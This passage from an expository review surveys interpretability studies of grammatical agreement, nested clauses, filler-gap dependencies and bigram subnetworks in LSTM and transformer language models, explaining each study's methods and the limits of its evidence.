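The network did well on easy sentences without its number units, so it also had to store number elsewhere. A probe could read the subject's number from the remaining units for several words, but after "the boy near the cars" it returned plural instead of singular, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units, and removing them made the network worse at sentences like "the boy greets".

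Behaviour alone could not show whether attraction errors come from an unreliable hierarchical rule or from a rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun. This LSTM seems to have had something like both. The researchers found that the number units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units might have interfered.

### Nested clauses

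A mechanism with so few units might have trouble tracking two subjects at once. The 2019 study left relative clauses out of its removal tests. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction in Italian, using Gulordava's Italian LSTM and 19 others that differed only in their random starting weights.

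All 20 networks again stored long-distance number information in a few units. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more lowered it to about 10%, because the networks then predicted the singular almost every time. Gender, which Italian adjectives share with the noun they describe, had its own small set of units.

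The researchers then compared sentences like these, translated from Italian:

- The son says that the friend next to the boy knows …
- The son that the boy observes avoids …
- The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids …

In the first sentence, the main number unit in Gulordava's network stored the number of "son", cleared it after "says", and then stored the number of "friend". This rules out the possibility that the network simply tracked the first noun, because it would then still be storing the number of "son" at "knows". The network made almost no errors on such sentences.

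In the second sentence, the unit held the number of "son" until "avoids". The inner verb, "observes", comes directly after its subject, so the short-range units could handle it, and the network did better than chance. In the third sentence, "next to the fathers" separates "girl" from "loves", so the short-range units could not help, and the number unit was still holding the number of "son". When the two subjects in sentences like this differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did much better on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject.

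A network with a full hierarchical rule should be able to keep track of both subjects. This network's mechanism follows sentence structure but can track only one long-distance subject at a time. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network does not process nested structures in a genuinely recursive way.

People find these sentences difficult as well. Lakretz and colleagues asked 61 Italian students to detect agreement errors, and the students, like the networks, missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. In the hardest condition they did only slightly better than chance. The researchers suggest that networks and people might differ in degree, with networks able to handle one long dependency at a time and people two.

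In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in transformers. GPT-2 XL almost always chose the correct form of the inner verb in "The keys that the man holds are". With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", its accuracy fell below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other nouns were plural. The study tested only behaviour, so it does not show that transformers fail for the same reason as the LSTMs.

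The result also depended on the procedure. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback throughout, while the models had no preparation. After reading two correct sentences with shorter nested clauses, Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight example sentences, its error rate stayed below 10%. A poor score without preparation is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot handle a structure. The evidence about the LSTMs is stronger because the researchers predicted the failure from the units before testing for it.

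### Agreement in impossible languages

If an LSTM learns a mechanism that follows English sentence structure, it might have a natural tendency to look for such structure, or it might learn whatever patterns its training text contains. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, tested this by retraining Gulordava's LSTM on versions of English that no human community would speak. In each version, the sentence was normal up to a randomly placed marker and then changed in one of three ways:

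- Reversed: the rest of the sentence runs backwards. "The man whose dog barks likes apples" becomes "The man whose dog", the marker, and "apples likes barks".
- Repeated: one word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes. In the test, this word is the wrong form of the verb, so "The dog barks" becomes "The dog", the marker, 23 copies of "bark", and finally "barks".
- Shuffled: a fixed code replaces every later word with a different one, so "barks likes apples" might become "and copy Simpson".

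The networks learned agreement across the marker nearly as well as in normal English:

| | Normal English | Reversed | Shuffled | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 |
| Standard error | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

None of the differences was significant, but the standard errors were so large that the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the LSTM lacks a bias towards the kinds of structure found in human languages. They cite experiments in which people struggled to learn rules based on reversal or counting, or seemed to use different mental resources for them.

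This counts against treating the network as a model of how children learn. It also weakens any argument that LSTMs must have learned hierarchical structure from English because they are biased toward it. But it does not show that they failed to learn it, since a flexible learner could learn a hierarchical rule from English and a counting rule from text that requires counting. Everything before the marker in these tests is also normal English, so the network could identify the subject in the usual way and then carry its number across the strange material.

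### Whether the weights contain one concept of number

Mitchell and Bowers also looked for a single concept of number in the network's weights. They considered the two number units insufficient evidence, because the units made a limited contribution to overall performance and removing them does not show whether different sentences rely on the same machinery. Their own method starts from the network's preference for a singular verb, where a score is the value that the network converts into a probability:

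preference = score(barks | the dog) − score(bark | the dog)

For each weight in the recurrent layers, they calculated how much a tiny change would alter this preference. They then used cosine similarity to compare the resulting lists of numbers, one for each sentence. A value of 1 means that the same weights matter in the same direction, 0 means no overall relation, and −1 means that they matter in opposite directions. The measure also indicates how much learning from one sentence would carry over to another.

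Different verbs after the same opening, such as "the dog barks" and "the dog eats", had a typical similarity of about 0.35, while entirely different sentences had a similarity close to zero. But in a network trained on partly reversed text, the normal and reversed versions of the same sentence had a similarity of about 0.7. Mitchell and Bowers inferred that the network has no general mechanism for agreement and uses different weights for different cases, but shares weights between natural and unnatural structures that people seem to keep separate. The last comparison is uneven, though, because the two versions share their verb and their opening words.

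They also compared singular with plural sentences. If a network has one concept of agreement, learning to prefer "barks" after "the dog" should also help it prefer "bark" after "the dogs". The preference for a singular verb should then rise in one sentence and fall in the other, making the similarity negative. But more than three-quarters were positive. Learning a correct singular verb tended to make singular verbs more probable after plural subjects as well as singular ones.

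This is evidence against a concept of number that dominates the whole network, but a smaller shared mechanism could escape the measure. Consider a toy network in which *s* is 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one:

preference = *w* × *s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃

If *w* is 1 and the other three weights are 0, the network always chooses the right verb using a single distinction between singular and plural. Small changes to the four weights have effects of (1, 1, 1, 1) for a singular subject and (−1, 1, 1, 1) for a plural one. The similarity between these effects is 0.5, because three of the four weights affect singular verbs regardless of the subject. In a real network, thousands of such weights could hide the few that matter for agreement.

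Evidence from the unit studies is also mixed. The English LSTM had separate units for singular and plural, which fits the conclusion of Mitchell and Bowers. But in seven of the 20 Italian LSTMs, the most important unit stored singular and plural as opposite values, which is closer to a single concept of number. Neither study tested whether the same units control other expressions of number, such as "these" or "themselves".

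### A shared mechanism for gaps in transformers

The evidence on internal mechanisms discussed so far comes from recurrent networks. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied three transformers, Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same internal processes for different filler-gap constructions, which behavioural tests of transfer had left unclear.

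They took pairs of sentences such as these:

- I know who the man liked … (a full stop can come next)
- It was clear that the man liked … (an object such as "the boy" should come next)

The idea is to copy the information "there is a gap to fill" from the first sentence into the second and leave everything else alone. If **s** is the model's internal list of numbers at some word in the first sentence and **b** is the list at the matching word in the second, the intervention is

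new **b** = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

Here **a** is a direction in the space of possible lists, and **s**·**a** measures how far **s** extends along it. If **b** is (2, 5), **s** is (7, 1) and **a** is (1, 0), the new **b** is (7, 5), which differs from the old one only along **a**. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained **a** so that the swap would make the model predict the continuation of the first sentence, in this case a full stop.

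They trained the direction **a** on some constructions and tested it on others, from a set of seven that included embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalisation. Two controls checked that the method was not just finding a direction that works for anything. The first was subject-verb agreement. The second was the choice between a full stop and an object after verbs like "ran" and "liked", which involves no filler. A direction that only made full stops more likely would have worked on the second control too.

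The directions transferred to constructions that the researchers had left out of training, and had significantly larger effects there than on either control at every position in single-clause sentences. This is direct evidence that the transformers use partly shared information for constructions that look different. The result contrasts with the behavioural finding that an LSTM learned each construction separately. However, the transformers were much larger, so the difference may not come from the type of network.

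Sharing between constructions was incomplete. Even within one construction, transfer was weaker between fillers for people and fillers for things, although the usual grammatical analysis treats "who" and "what" alike. Similar constructions shared more. Common constructions tended to transfer more to others than rare ones did, but relative clauses transferred little despite being common. Directions from single-clause sentences also lost much of their effect in the middle of two-clause sentences, such as those where a verb like "say" introduces the clause with the gap. The effect recovered by the final verb, where the gap was.

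A shared direction also may not represent hierarchical structure. It could indicate only that a noun phrase is still missing, which is all that the linear rule "after a filler, expect a gap" requires. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test whether the signal switches off inside islands, which this study did not include. Boguraev and colleagues leave open how consistent a mechanism must be to count as a rule, noting that human grammar has exceptions too.

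### Word pairs inside a larger model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found the least abstract kind of knowledge, which words tend to follow which, inside transformers that predict text much better than a bigram model does. They searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters for a small set of weights that could act as a bigram model on its own. They kept the weights at their trained values and searched only for which ones to set to zero, rewarding predictions close to bigram probabilities and penalising each weight kept. The penalty excluded some scaling weights and the weights that convert words to and from lists of numbers, which were always kept.

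In every model, the search found a subnetwork whose surprisal correlated above 0.95 with bigram surprisal. About 10 million weights were enough, however large the model was. In the billion-parameter Pythia, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the searchable weights reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

Neural models resemble n-gram models most closely early in training and then diverge from them. In this Pythia model, the bigram subnetwork kept improving for more than 2,000 steps after the full model had begun to diverge. The subnetwork was still there at the end of training, so the model had added to its knowledge of word pairs without replacing it.

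Finding a bigram subnetwork shows only that the model's weights can produce bigram predictions, much as a probe shows only that information is readable. The search could find weaker versions even in networks with random weights. The evidence that trained models use the subnetwork comes from removing it. When Chang and Bergen did this, the models' predictions became far worse and their text became one common word repeated over and over. Removing a random set of weights of the same size and distribution had almost no effect.

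A model can therefore depend on word-pair statistics without being limited to them, so a close match to n-gram predictions on ordinary text does not rule out a more abstract mechanism. The LSTM with both long-range and short-range number units is a similar case, although its short-range units store the number of the latest noun rather than word-pair statistics. The claim that transformers combine word-pair statistics with a more abstract mechanism is still partly an inference. Chang and Bergen did not test grammar, and the models in which Boguraev and colleagues found a shared filler-gap direction were all larger than any that Chang and Bergen searched for bigrams.
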